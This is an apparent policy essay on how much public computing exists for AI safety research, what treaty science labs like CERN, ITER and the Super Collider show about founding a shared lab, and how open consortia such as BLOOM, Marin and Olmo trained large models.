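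Salaries are an additional cost. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI and its partners found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model, hardware for 47–67% and energy for only 2–6%. Staff therefore add between 40% and 95% to the bill for chips and electricity. University researchers earn much less than people at frontier companies, but small experiments need more labour per GPU-hour. A team of five may spend months preparing a run that takes a weekend, and staff cost more than chips for everything in the upper half of the table.

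### Europe's public machines

The EU buys supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a partnership with member states and a few other countries. EuroHPC oversees 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller regional access points, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Its strongest machine for AI is JUPITER in Germany, with an estimated capacity of 24,000 H100s. A second large machine, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

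If JUPITER ran nonstop for a year, it would supply about 210 million GPU-hours, twice EFAI's reported allotment, but climate scientists, physicists and others use it too. In 2024, Bas and Acelas found that EuroHPC's access scheme for AI offered at most 20% of the time on suitable machines, which on JUPITER would be about 42 million GPU-hours. AI researchers could also apply through the general schemes, competing with all other applicants.

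The planned gigafactories would be much larger. Published figures for their funding range from €1 billion to €30 billion, mostly because they cover different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €30 billion | €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment | Hoped-for total |
| €20 billion | The InvestAI Facility, announced in February 2025 | Political target |
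| €10 billion | The most that the EU and member states would pay over both building phases | Four-fifths depends on the next EU budget |
| €4.12 billion | Legal ceiling on the EU's contribution to all of EuroHPC | Includes supercomputers and AI Factories |
| €1 billion | EU money for the first phase | Committed |
| At least €1 billion | Matching money from member states for the first phase | Some national budgets unfinished |

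EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) offer €100 million in EU money for each of four medium-sized gigafactory sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. Member states must at least match what the EU pays, so public money for the first phase comes to about €2 billion. That sum is not quite certain. In November 2026, EuroHPC moved the deadline for bids for the medium-sized sites to February 2027 to give governments time to finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The EU could add up to €4 billion in a second phase if its next long-term budget provides the money. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) explains the €4.12 billion ceiling, which is easy to mistake for a gigafactory budget.

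The number of chips also depends on the phase. In the first phase, the tender requires at least the equivalent of 25,000 H100s for a medium-sized site and 40,000 for a large one, or 220,000 across all seven sites. The second phase would raise that total to 600,000. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reported at least 100,000 chips for each site, but the tender requires that many only of large sites in the second phase.

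Private consortia will build and run these sites, at an estimated €4–5 billion or more each. Governments will not own them, and the public money will buy computing time over five years. Spread evenly, €2 billion comes to €400 million a year, which would buy 150–300 million GPU-hours at the prices Denain and Wu use. The true amount is likely to be lower because the tender asks for managed services, not bare chips. In the first contracts, 40–50% of the time is for ready-made AI services aimed at public offices and small companies. Researchers who want to train or fine-tune models would share the rest, perhaps 80–170 million GPU-hours a year for all purposes in all participating countries.

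That is a useful amount if safety researchers can get a decent share of it. One per cent would cover ten or more comparisons a year, each of four small models, and ten per cent would cover a single comparison of 70-billion-parameter models every year or two.

### The United States and Britain

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. Bas and Acelas list its pilot's 2024 capacity as 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, about the same as 3,800 H100s. They list NAIRR's estimated budget for 2024–2030 as $2.6 billion. At its 2024 capacity, the pilot could supply about 33 million GPU-hours a year, less than a fifth of JUPITER's total for a far larger research community.

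The US Department of Energy has much bigger machines, which its national laboratories use for both open science and weapons research. In October 2025 it announced that it would build Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, using 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Solstice would have more computing power than a large European gigafactory of the minimum size. How much safety research it could support would depend on the department, which has its own scientific programmes to serve.

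Tice and colleagues trained their models on Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's largest public AI machine. It has 5,448 chips similar to the H100 and can supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. One of those training runs would occupy the whole machine for less than four hours. Nvidia's pledge of $250 million over five years, if it leads to an agreement, would buy another 17–33 million GPU-hours a year at the same prices as before. Britain therefore has enough public computing for a serious programme of small-model experiments, though a single comparison of four 70-billion-parameter models would use more than a third of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

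None of this makes it possible to repeat a frontier-scale training run. If every chip in JUPITER, Isambard-AI and the 2024 version of NAIRR worked on one model for a year, they would supply about 290 million GPU-hours, fewer than it took to train Grok 4. They also could not train one model together efficiently, because they are in different places and run different software.

### Who has the world's computing power

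Abecassis and colleagues' count of AI chips in eight countries gives a rough idea of national shares. In October 2025, the United States had about 78% of the eight countries' computing power, China 17% and the other six members of the G7 together 6%. The underlying totals must be much too low. They put the whole United States at just over a million H100s, but Meta alone had planned to have the equivalent of 600,000 by the end of 2024, according to Bas and Acelas. The shares may still be about right if the count missed chips at a similar rate everywhere, but Chinese data centres are probably harder to find.

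Ownership is also concentrated among American companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so this figure doesn't show how much computing power is in the United States. In China, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

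Company budgets for 2026 are far larger than those of the public programmes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the €2 billion in first-phase gigafactory money in about three weeks. *EU Launches Call for Tenders to Establish Up to Seven AI Gigafactories* (Kalus, 2026), an article written with AI help, puts planned capital spending for the year at $180–190 billion for Alphabet and $125–145 billion for Meta, including spending unrelated to AI.

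All seven gigafactories together, at the minimum size for their second phase, would have less computing power than a single American site. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion.

A safety laboratory needs far fewer chips than the frontier developers because it has no customers to serve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. A safety programme with funding but no computing facility of its own could rent some of the remaining chips, and might well start sooner than one that waits for a data centre to be built.

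### Queues, short allocations and old chips

A yearly total of GPU-hours doesn't show when researchers can use them. Researchers usually have to compete for time on public machines. EuroHPC received 120 AI-related applications between 2021 and September 2023, according to Bas and Acelas. Only 30 of them were for the two schemes that offer large amounts of time, and eight of those projects were running by the end of the period. The other 22 may have been rejected or still waiting. Either way, few AI teams were doing large experiments on European public machines.

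Allocations in these schemes last a year, which is long enough for one big experiment but awkward for a series, because the second experiment usually depends on the result of the first. Suppose a team wins 17.5 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, about two-fifths of what the AI scheme could offer there in a year, and trains four 70-billion-parameter models. If the result is surprising, the team has to apply again before it can find out why, and may lose the engineers it hired while it waits. A shared laboratory with its own machine could run the next experiment without a new application.

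Large training runs also need thousands of connected chips at the same time. A million GPU-hours scattered over a year, in gaps between other people's jobs, cannot replace a block of 5,000 chips for eight days. The gigafactory tender addresses this, but it asks operators only to make their best efforts to provide such a block, by agreement with the public buyers. An operator with a paying customer on those chips could reasonably refuse. Governments that want to use the gigafactories for joint safety experiments would do better to write guaranteed blocks into their contracts.

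Chips also become outdated quickly. A gigafactory has up to 18 months to open after its contract is signed, and if frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 11 times as large by the end of that period. The tender gives some protection, since it favors bids with the newest chips and requires that the price per unit of performance not rise in the second phase. But the public payments for the first phase run for five years, and a chip bought at the start will be old by the end. Old chips can still train small models well, but they are much worse at running the newest open-weight models, which need more memory each year and which safety researchers most want to test.

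A fine-tuning study that needs a few hundred GPU-hours is too small for a scheme designed around supercomputers, however useful its results. Bas and Acelas recommended that EuroHPC lower the minimum amount of computing an AI project must request, so that more researchers on trustworthy AI could take part. They also suggested giving the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, a reserve of computing time to use at its discretion for evaluating frontier systems. Testers may have only a few weeks before a company releases a model, and competing for computing time could take longer than that.

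## How treaty laboratories were founded, paid for and sometimes cancelled

A laboratory with its own machines would not have to compete for computing time, but the countries that owned it would have to agree on what to buy and then keep paying for years. Physicists have been persuading governments to do this since the 1950s, with mixed results. CERN has lasted more than 70 years and found the Higgs boson, which it built its largest machine to look for. ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, is many years late. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator in Texas, when about a fifth of it was complete.

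### CERN's rules

CERN took nearly five years to found. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* starts in December 1949, when the physicist Louis de Broglie sent a conference in Lausanne a message proposing a laboratory shared by several countries. In June 1950 UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, passed a resolution in favour of regional laboratories. European governments set up a planning council in February 1952 and agreed on a convention on 1 July 1953. The convention came into force on 29 September 1954 with twelve founding members.

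The American physicist Isidor Rabi had drafted the UNESCO resolution. In a blog post supporting a CERN for AI, Seifert argues that American officials saw the laboratory as a way to tie West Germany to its neighbours and to keep European physicists working on accelerators instead of reactors, which might slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Seifert admits that this account rests on about 20 hours of research and a good deal of inference, so it is uncertain, but it fits the treaty, which limits the laboratory to research on high-energy particles, a part of nuclear science with little military use.

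CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members may withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their security. Staff may not take instructions from any government. The convention also specifies the first two accelerators by type and energy, so governments knew which machines they were agreeing to fund.

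Each member pays in proportion to its national income, averaged over three years, and the council resets the shares every three years. Every member has one vote in the council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, budgets need two-thirds of the members voting, and new programmes need two-thirds of all members. A country that falls more than two years behind with its payments loses its vote. Members can opt out of programmes as long as they join at least one of the basic ones. Countries that join late pay towards machines that the others have already bought.

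In 2026, CERN is charging its 25 member states 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Germany's share is 252 million (20.4%), Britain's 186 million, France's 160 million and Estonia's 2 million. Associate members such as India and Brazil add about 44 million. The large payers have some protection against being outvoted by the small ones. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the Finance Committee could recommend the report to the council only with the support of members paying at least 51% of contributions. Germany, Britain, France and Italy together pay 58%, so they could block a recommendation, although each country has one vote in the council itself.

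### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), shows how slowly a treaty laboratory can work and that it can recover from serious setbacks. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, dates the plan to 1984, when European physicists settled on a proton collider that would fit into a 27-kilometre tunnel CERN was already building for another machine. CERN's council approved it only in 1996, after CERN had secured money and equipment from non-members, including Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. In September 2008, dozens of its superconducting magnets failed. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, the machine's main goal, on 4 July 2012, 16 years after approval.

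By 2009 the cost had risen from 2.8 billion francs to more than 4.3 billion, or about $10 billion including labour and donated equipment. Riordan credits CERN's council with getting the project through these problems. When a large overrun came to light in 2001, the members' representatives dealt with it among themselves, and the project never faced a yearly vote on whether to continue. The project also benefited from CERN's existing tunnel, older machines it could reuse, and engineers who had worked together for decades.

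### ITER and payment in parts

ITER has a much wider membership. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States each contribute an equal share of construction, about 9%, while Europe, as host, contributes almost half. Nuclear Engineering International reports that nine-tenths of the contributions come as finished components, systems or buildings rather than cash. This lets governments spend the money at home, where their own companies learn to make fusion equipment.

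The arrangement makes the machine harder to assemble. Its vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, consists of nine 440-tonne sectors that have to fit together. Europe was responsible for seven and South Korea for two until 2016, when South Korea took over two of Europe's, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The arrangement also prevents anyone from giving a precise total cost because, as ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* explains, governments mostly don't have to publish what their components cost them.

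Engineers began building ITER in 2010 and hoped to produce the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. The project has since replaced its schedule twice. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the last two versions.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief test at low energy | 2034, as the start of research |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 |
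| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER is now due to start operating in 2034, nine years later than previously planned, but the delay is less serious than it looks because the machine will be much more complete when it starts. Managers blamed the pandemic, repairs to faulty components and overly optimistic planning. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* traces the idea back to 1985, so researchers who were young then will have retired before the reactor runs.

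*Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) gives an original cost of €5.9 billion for the whole ITER project, which had grown to about €20 billion by 2016. In 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. These figures probably don't cover the same costs, since an earlier estimate of Europe's contribution, €21.2 billion, also included running the reactor and dismantling it (Science|Business, *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources*). According to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, the auditors doubt that Europe's nuclear research budget can keep up with the increases, and the project's end date has moved from 2042 to 2059.

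The work has gone better since the last change of plan. By July 2026 engineers had installed six of the nine sectors, the sixth almost six months early. None of the seven members has left. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia has kept its role despite EU sanctions because the project still relies on Russian expertise and technology. Members that supply parts nobody else makes are hard to expel and have a strong reason to stay.

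### The Super Collider and yearly budgets

President Reagan approved the Super Collider in 1987, at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. It would have had an 87-kilometre ring and almost three times the energy of the LHC. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989 and $8.25 billion in 1991. *Federal Research* (June 1993), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, warned that the total would exceed $11 billion. These figures are not fully comparable, because the first was in 1988 dollars and left out some necessary items, including about $500 million for particle detectors.

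Some of the increase came from Congress's limits on each year's funding, which the auditors calculated would add $1.6–2.4 billion by stretching out construction. The delays and added cost made the project look badly run, which made the next year's money harder to get. Management was also a problem. For years, the laboratory had no working system for tracking costs.

Foreign money might have saved the Superconducting Super Collider. The Department of Energy had hoped for $2.6 billion from Texas and foreign governments, but Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) reports that the only foreign pledge was $50 million from India. Reagan's energy secretary had called the collider an American project under American leadership, and officials asked for contributions after American physicists had fixed the design. Japan, the most likely large partner, never committed. Congress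 cancelled the project on 21 October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion.

Riordan thinks the project was too large for one country, and that a smaller collider at an existing American laboratory would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson first. This is plausible, though easier to see now that physicists know how light the particle is. Physicists at the time wanted enough energy to be sure of finding something.

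### The Human Brain Project and its critics

The Human Brain Project was more like an AI laboratory than any accelerator is, because its main instrument was a supercomputer. In January 2013 the EU promised the neuroscientist Henry Markram and his partners about €1 billion over ten years to simulate a human brain. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* describes a secret jury of 25 experts, very few of them neuroscientists, and a European Commission that wanted the continent's industry to catch up in computing. Many neuroscientists did not believe the simulation would work, or that it would explain much about thought or memory if it did.

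In July 2014 critics of the Human Brain Project published an open letter against it, which soon had more than 800 signatures. The signatories threatened to boycott its partner projects, which had to raise about half of the total funding, according to Frégnac and Laurent in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* A mediation committee of 27 scientists examined the dispute, and all but two sided with the critics on almost every point. The committee found that Markram and two colleagues controlled how the project divided its money among 112 institutions, and that some of the money went to their own work. In February 2015 the project's board voted to disband its three-person executive committee.

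The Human Brain Project had received €607 million by the time it ended in September 2023, according to Healthcare in Europe's *The Human Brain Project* (2023), but it had not simulated a whole brain. It produced more than 160 digital tools and applications and a shared research platform, EBRAINS. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* summarises a strongly positive assessment by a panel the European Commission appointed. So the money was not wasted, but the lasting results were the shared data and software, which even the critics had supported, rather than a whole-brain simulation.

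American neuroscientists had similar doubts about their government's BRAIN Initiative, announced in April 2013. The National Institute of Mental Health paused the programme for a year while 15 leading researchers held public workshops to decide what it should do. They chose to develop better tools for measuring and stimulating the brain, and many teams then competed for grants. This was slower and less exciting than a promise to build a brain, but neuroscientists had helped to write the plan.

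### The Space Station and rival governments

In January 1998, 15 countries signed the agreement that governs the International Space Station, among them the United States and Russia, which had been Cold War enemies less than ten years before. The first module went into orbit that November, and the first long-stay crew arrived in November 2000. Most estimates of the total cost are above $100 billion. NASA leads the partnership, but each partner owns the modules it supplies, and they settle many of their debts by barter, for example by carrying cargo or astronauts for one another.

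The station also had political protection that the Super Collider lacked. The House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the station in June 1993, but Congress kept it and cancelled the collider a few months later. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) attributes this partly to jobs, since the station supported far more of them in far more places. By this reasoning, the Super Collider was big enough to attract budget cutters but too small to have defenders in every state.

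American and Russian crews kept working together on the International Space Station after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They had little choice, because the Russian section supplies much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit and the American section supplies electricity to the Russian one. This dependence would be hard to recreate with an AI model, because a country that left a joint project with a copy of the weights could run the model without its former partners. The station partnership also does not include China, which has built its own station. American law has restricted NASA's dealings with China since 2011.

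### Buying chips instead of magnets

Countries shared the LHC because no company would build such a machine and no single European country wanted to pay for it. Chips are on general sale, so any rich country could pay for the comparison of four 70-billion-parameter models on its own. Cost is a strong reason for a treaty only when the experiments are near the frontier.

Governments could recover some of their money from a failed AI laboratory by selling its chips, or they could turn the chips over to other users, whereas the Super Collider's tunnel was worth almost nothing after cancellation. But because the chips have other uses, they would also be harder to reserve for the laboratory's own research. The laboratory would constantly get requests to lend them out, for example to help a local start-up, which CERN does not get for the LHC. Its engineers would also get job offers from companies,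 which most accelerator physicists do not.

Time is a bigger problem, because AI chips become outdated much faster than accelerators. CERN's members are still using the LHC, and Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that they hope to decide on a successor by 2028. If an AI laboratory took as long to found as CERN did, a treaty that specified its hardware, as CERN's convention specified its accelerators, would be out of date before the laboratory opened.

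An AI treaty would do better to fix yearly payments and let the laboratory decide what to buy or rent. CERN's system of contributions already works much like this. A laboratory with CERN's income that spent a third of it on computing could rent roughly 140–270 million GPU-hours a year at the prices used earlier, even counting a franc as only one dollar. That is more than EFAI's reported allotment. Some proposals that use CERN's name are for much larger institutions. The plan from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, would cost seven or eight times as much per year as CERN does.

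### Valuable results and an unsettled programme

CERN can promise to publish everything because a measurement of the Higgs boson is no use to a rival company or army, whereas a better way to train models could be worth billions to either. Members of an AI laboratory would therefore argue about who owns the results, and each would want its own companies to do the work. That can lead to payments in kind, as it did at ITER. In AI, the equivalent would be for every country to contribute a cluster at home, with its own chips and software, and the laboratory would have to make the clusters work together.

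CERN's founders avoided much of this trouble by choosing a harmless part of a dangerous science. An AI laboratory could try to do the same by working on evaluations and on ways to verify claims about models, areas that Bucknall and colleagues also thought most suitable for cooperation between rivals. The boundary between harmless and dangerous work would be less secure than CERN's, because a developer can also use a test for dangerous abilities to learn which abilities its model lacks. Keeping to these areas would still exclude most of the work that companies would pay for.

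The lack of an agreed experiment seems to me the most serious difference. Particle physicists wanted a proton collider and argued mainly about its size. Supporters of a CERN for AI still disagree about its purpose and even about whether it should have one central site, as GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, noted when announcing a debate on the idea. Wright warns that the comparison can make people wrongly think they know how to build such an institution. The Human Brain Project is an example of the trouble that can follow when governments choose a goal before researchers agree on it.

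Safety researchers do agree on some smaller experiments. Few would object, for instance, to repeating the study of good and bad examples in training data with larger models and more runs. A year of public workshops like those of the BRAIN Initiative might produce a list of such experiments, and would cost far less than building a laboratory for the wrong experiment.

### Starting small

Supporters of an AI laboratory can reply that it could be founded in stages. A computing cluster can train models with only a fifth of its chips installed, whereas a partly built collider cannot collide particles, and ITER has yet to produce any plasma after 16 years of construction. Countries could begin with rented chips and a few experiments, publish the results, and add money and members if the work proved useful. They would not need a treaty at first, so they could start within months.

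CERN's history partly supports this. It began with two accelerators, the smaller one fairly modest, and built later machines as extensions of earlier ones. The Super Collider's planners tried to start with a huge machine at a new site. Riordan and two co-authors estimate that this added about $2 billion to the cost.

CERN's members committed to regular payments before its first machine existed, but a small AI project would start without that security. Its funders could lose interest after a change of government, or keep it small, running cheap experiments that universities can already do. If they want it to grow, they should agree at the start which results would justify a larger budget and who would pay for it.

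## Training one model across many institutions

Since 2021, volunteers, universities and non-profit organisations have trained and published several large language models. They started small, on borrowed machines and without a treaty. Hundreds of people in dozens of countries have managed to agree on what should go into a model, but a small team working on one machine has nearly always done the training.

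### BLOOM and Pythia

BLOOM involved more people than any later project of this kind. It came out of BigScience, an open collaboration that Hugging Face and French language researchers built around a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and organised themselves into 30 working groups, and hundreds of them contributed directly to the project's releases. The model has 176 billion parameters, one billion more than OpenAI's GPT-3. Training took about 1.1 million GPU-hours over three and a half months, on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100.

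BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. In English it did about as well as the original GPT-3, which was two years old by then, and worse than newer models that companies had trained to follow instructions. Some of that gap came from BigScience's choice to train BLOOM on 46 human languages, with English making up only about 30% of the text.

EleutherAI, a volunteer group that became a non-profit institute, built the Pythia models (2023) to help researchers understand training, whether or not anyone would use them as assistants. It trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers can use these to see when a model memorised a passage, or whether a larger model learned a skill earlier than a smaller one. Souly and colleagues resumed training from a Pythia checkpoint in their backdoor experiment,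 which is typical of how people have used the suite.

Pythia is now badly out of date. Its largest model does little better than guess on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, according to *Introducing Olmicro*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 to replace Pythia. It comes in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and has 1,707 checkpoints. The smallest model takes about a day to pre-train on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours, so a university group could train it many times and measure how much its results vary by chance.

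### Winning machine time

A group without its own supercomputer has to plan around the computing it can borrow. Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford University in 2024, trained its early models on chips donated by Google. For its largest model, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated computing (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Open Athena is the non-profit that now employs all of Marin's full-time engineers.

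The gift gave Marin 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips from mid-July 2026, and the team wanted the best model it could get by December. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a schedule of about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Every week the team asked whether another week speeding up the code would produce a better model by December than starting training immediately. It also avoided unfamiliar designs, because there would be no time to start again. A safety experiment on borrowed chips would face the same time pressure, and repeat runs would be the part most likely to be cut.

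Switzerland had an easier arrangement. The team behind Apertus, a model published in September 2025, came mainly from the two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and from CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also lists several other Swiss institutions and a law firm. CSCS ran the machine and was a member of the project, so it had its own reasons to keep the training run going.

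Europe's largest consortium has taken longer to start a large training run. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 to build open models for all the EU's official languages. It has 20 partners and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS's *OpenEuroLLM*. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines. At that point it was still experimenting with smaller models to prepare for its main ones. The consortium can't treat the grant as one block of time, because it covers different types of chip in four countries.

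EuroLLM, a separate European project, finished its model first. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports pre-training a 22-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens. The team was then due to receive a further 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER for work on speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty*.

### Agreeing on data and languages

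BigScience made most use of its large membership when choosing the text for BLOOM. It started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to help. It then let any three people fluent in another language add that language if they promised to choose the sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed junk text in each language.

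The rule gave people a reason to join, but some languages had little text to collect. The corpus contains 485 billion bytes of English but only about 170,000 bytes, roughly the length of a short novel, of Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa. The volunteers couldn't hand-pick enough text to train the model, so 38% of the corpus came from a general crawl of the web.

BigScience found it harder to settle the rights to its training text than to choose the languages. It wanted an international organisation through which the owners of text could govern its use, but ran out of time to set one up before training began. It could redistribute only 223 of the corpus's 498 parts and asked researchers to apply for the rest. BLOOM therefore falls somewhat short of being a fully open model.

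Marin chose its data mixture mostly by experiment. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team gathered 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and known test answers, and sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and used their scores to estimate the best mixture. This method is quick and needs no committee, but it optimises only for the tests somebody chose. Held also notes that most of the text came from a handful of open-source laboratories.

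OpenEuroLLM's approach is between the two. It keeps a common catalogue of training data, and OpenEuroLLM (2026) reports that it has put copies of the data on several EuroHPC machines so that teams don't each have to prepare and store their own. It has also generated synthetic text for languages that have too little.

Choosing training text would be easier for a safety consortium in one respect. In an experiment like the one by Tice and colleagues, the models differ in only a small part of their training text, and the rest just has to be the same for every model. Members could use an existing corpus for the rest and debate only the one or two per cent they want to vary.

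### Code, trial runs and failures

Partners with different machines need code that gives the same result on each. To test this, Ai2 trained one copy of its first OLMo model on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland with AMD chips, and another on a commercial cluster of Nvidia chips (*OLMo*, 2024). After 2 trillion tokens, the two copies scored almost the same. This is encouraging for a project whose members contribute computing in kind, although the two clusters trained separate copies and did not have to work together.

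Chips fail in any long training run. While BLOOM was training on Jean Zay, one or two failed each week, so the team kept spare machines ready and saved a checkpoint every three hours. A software bug and full disks caused the worst interruptions, which lasted five to ten hours.

Training Marin's 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 was harder. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days. Marin's retrospective says that training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, apart from sudden jumps in the model's error. The run was public, so outsiders could see the jumps too. Some told the team the run was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. The team had to change the model's design partway through and move to a more stable set of chips. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, concludes that one full-time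 person is not enough for such a run.

By 2026 Marin had ten full-time staff, and Hall called the next large run "almost boringly" smooth. The system recovered from hardware failures without anyone's help. The run went smoothly in large part because the team had spent the weeks before launch running as many trials as it could and checking the results by eye. One bug appeared in about one trial in ten, and in only one step out of 10,000 within those trials. In another trial, raising a single setting by 20% increased the largest spikes in one part of the training signal from six times the usual level to about 60 times. A volunteer group that got its chips on the day training started would have found these problems during the run.

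Trials like these use most of the computing. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts every GPU-hour behind Olmo 3, Ai2's 2025 family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The final runs took 1.5 million GPU-hours, while experiments, failed attempts and tuning took 6.8 million, or 82% of the total. The team used another 4.9 million hours on slower AMD chips to generate training data. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price, the 8.3 million hours on Nvidia chips would cost nearly $17 million. Denain and Wu found a similar ratio at companies, so the extra cost doesn't seem to come from commercial secrecy or waste. A consortium that budgets only for the final run will run out of computing before it can start that run.

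### How far behind the models were

The table uses the cost formula from earlier, which gives a common measure even where a project didn't publish its GPU-hours.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Machine and time | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 384 A100s, 3.5 months | About level with the GPT-3 of 2020 |
| OpenEuroLLM reference models (2025) | 2.15 billion, 38 models | 100 billion each | 1.3 × 10^21 each | LUMI, 3,000 GPU-hours each | Baselines for comparing languages |
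| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Swiss national supercomputer | Behind smaller open-weight models on most tests |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Up to 1,024 H100s, 56 days | Close to open-weight models of its size |
| Marin Snowball (2026) | 67 billion, 2 billion in use per token | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | Google chips | 9–15 months behind open-weight models of its size |
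| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion in use per token | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 768 GB200s, about 80 days | Finished pre-training on 5 November |

A consortium can be useful before its main training run. OpenEuroLLM (2025), for example, worked with another European project to release 38 small models with checkpoints, all the same size and each trained on a different language. OpenEuroLLM (2025) later added models of 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which other groups can use to check whether their own runs are going normally.

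Apertus used the most computing of any model in the table but scored well below Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues compared both with other models on 16 tests, and Apertus scored lower than Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, on 14 of them. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Apertus got 0.1% and the extended version of Olmo 3 got 78%. The comparison puts Apertus at a disadvantage, because Ai2 had trained its model to reason at length before answering and the Swiss team had not. The Swiss team had also worked on languages and legal compliance, which these tests hardly measure. Still, the comparison suggests that public projects can catch up most cheaply through post-training. Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size, on seven of the 16 tests, though Ai2 had trained it on about a sixth as much text.

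Catching up this way has its own difficulties. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, says that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning and that public software lags behind what frontier companies use. He estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind open-weight models of similar size. The best closed models are even further ahead.

The gap in computing is larger. Training Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computing as Apertus, which came out two months later, and 200 times as much as Marin's largest model, which finished training more than a year later. Better algorithms have made up for some of the difference, but no public project has used nearly as much computing as the frontier models.

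### Training on machines that are far apart

So far, each of these models has been trained in one place at a time. If several countries combined their machines for a single training run, they would have to deal with slow connections between sites.

Normally, each group of chips works on different text, and after every step the groups average their corrections to the weights. A model with 10 billion parameters needs one 16-bit (two-byte) correction for each, or 20 gigabytes per exchange. Inside a data centre, this exchange takes moments. Over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, it takes 160 seconds to send the corrections and another 160 to receive the average. The computing for one step might take ten seconds, so the chips would be idle 97% of the time.

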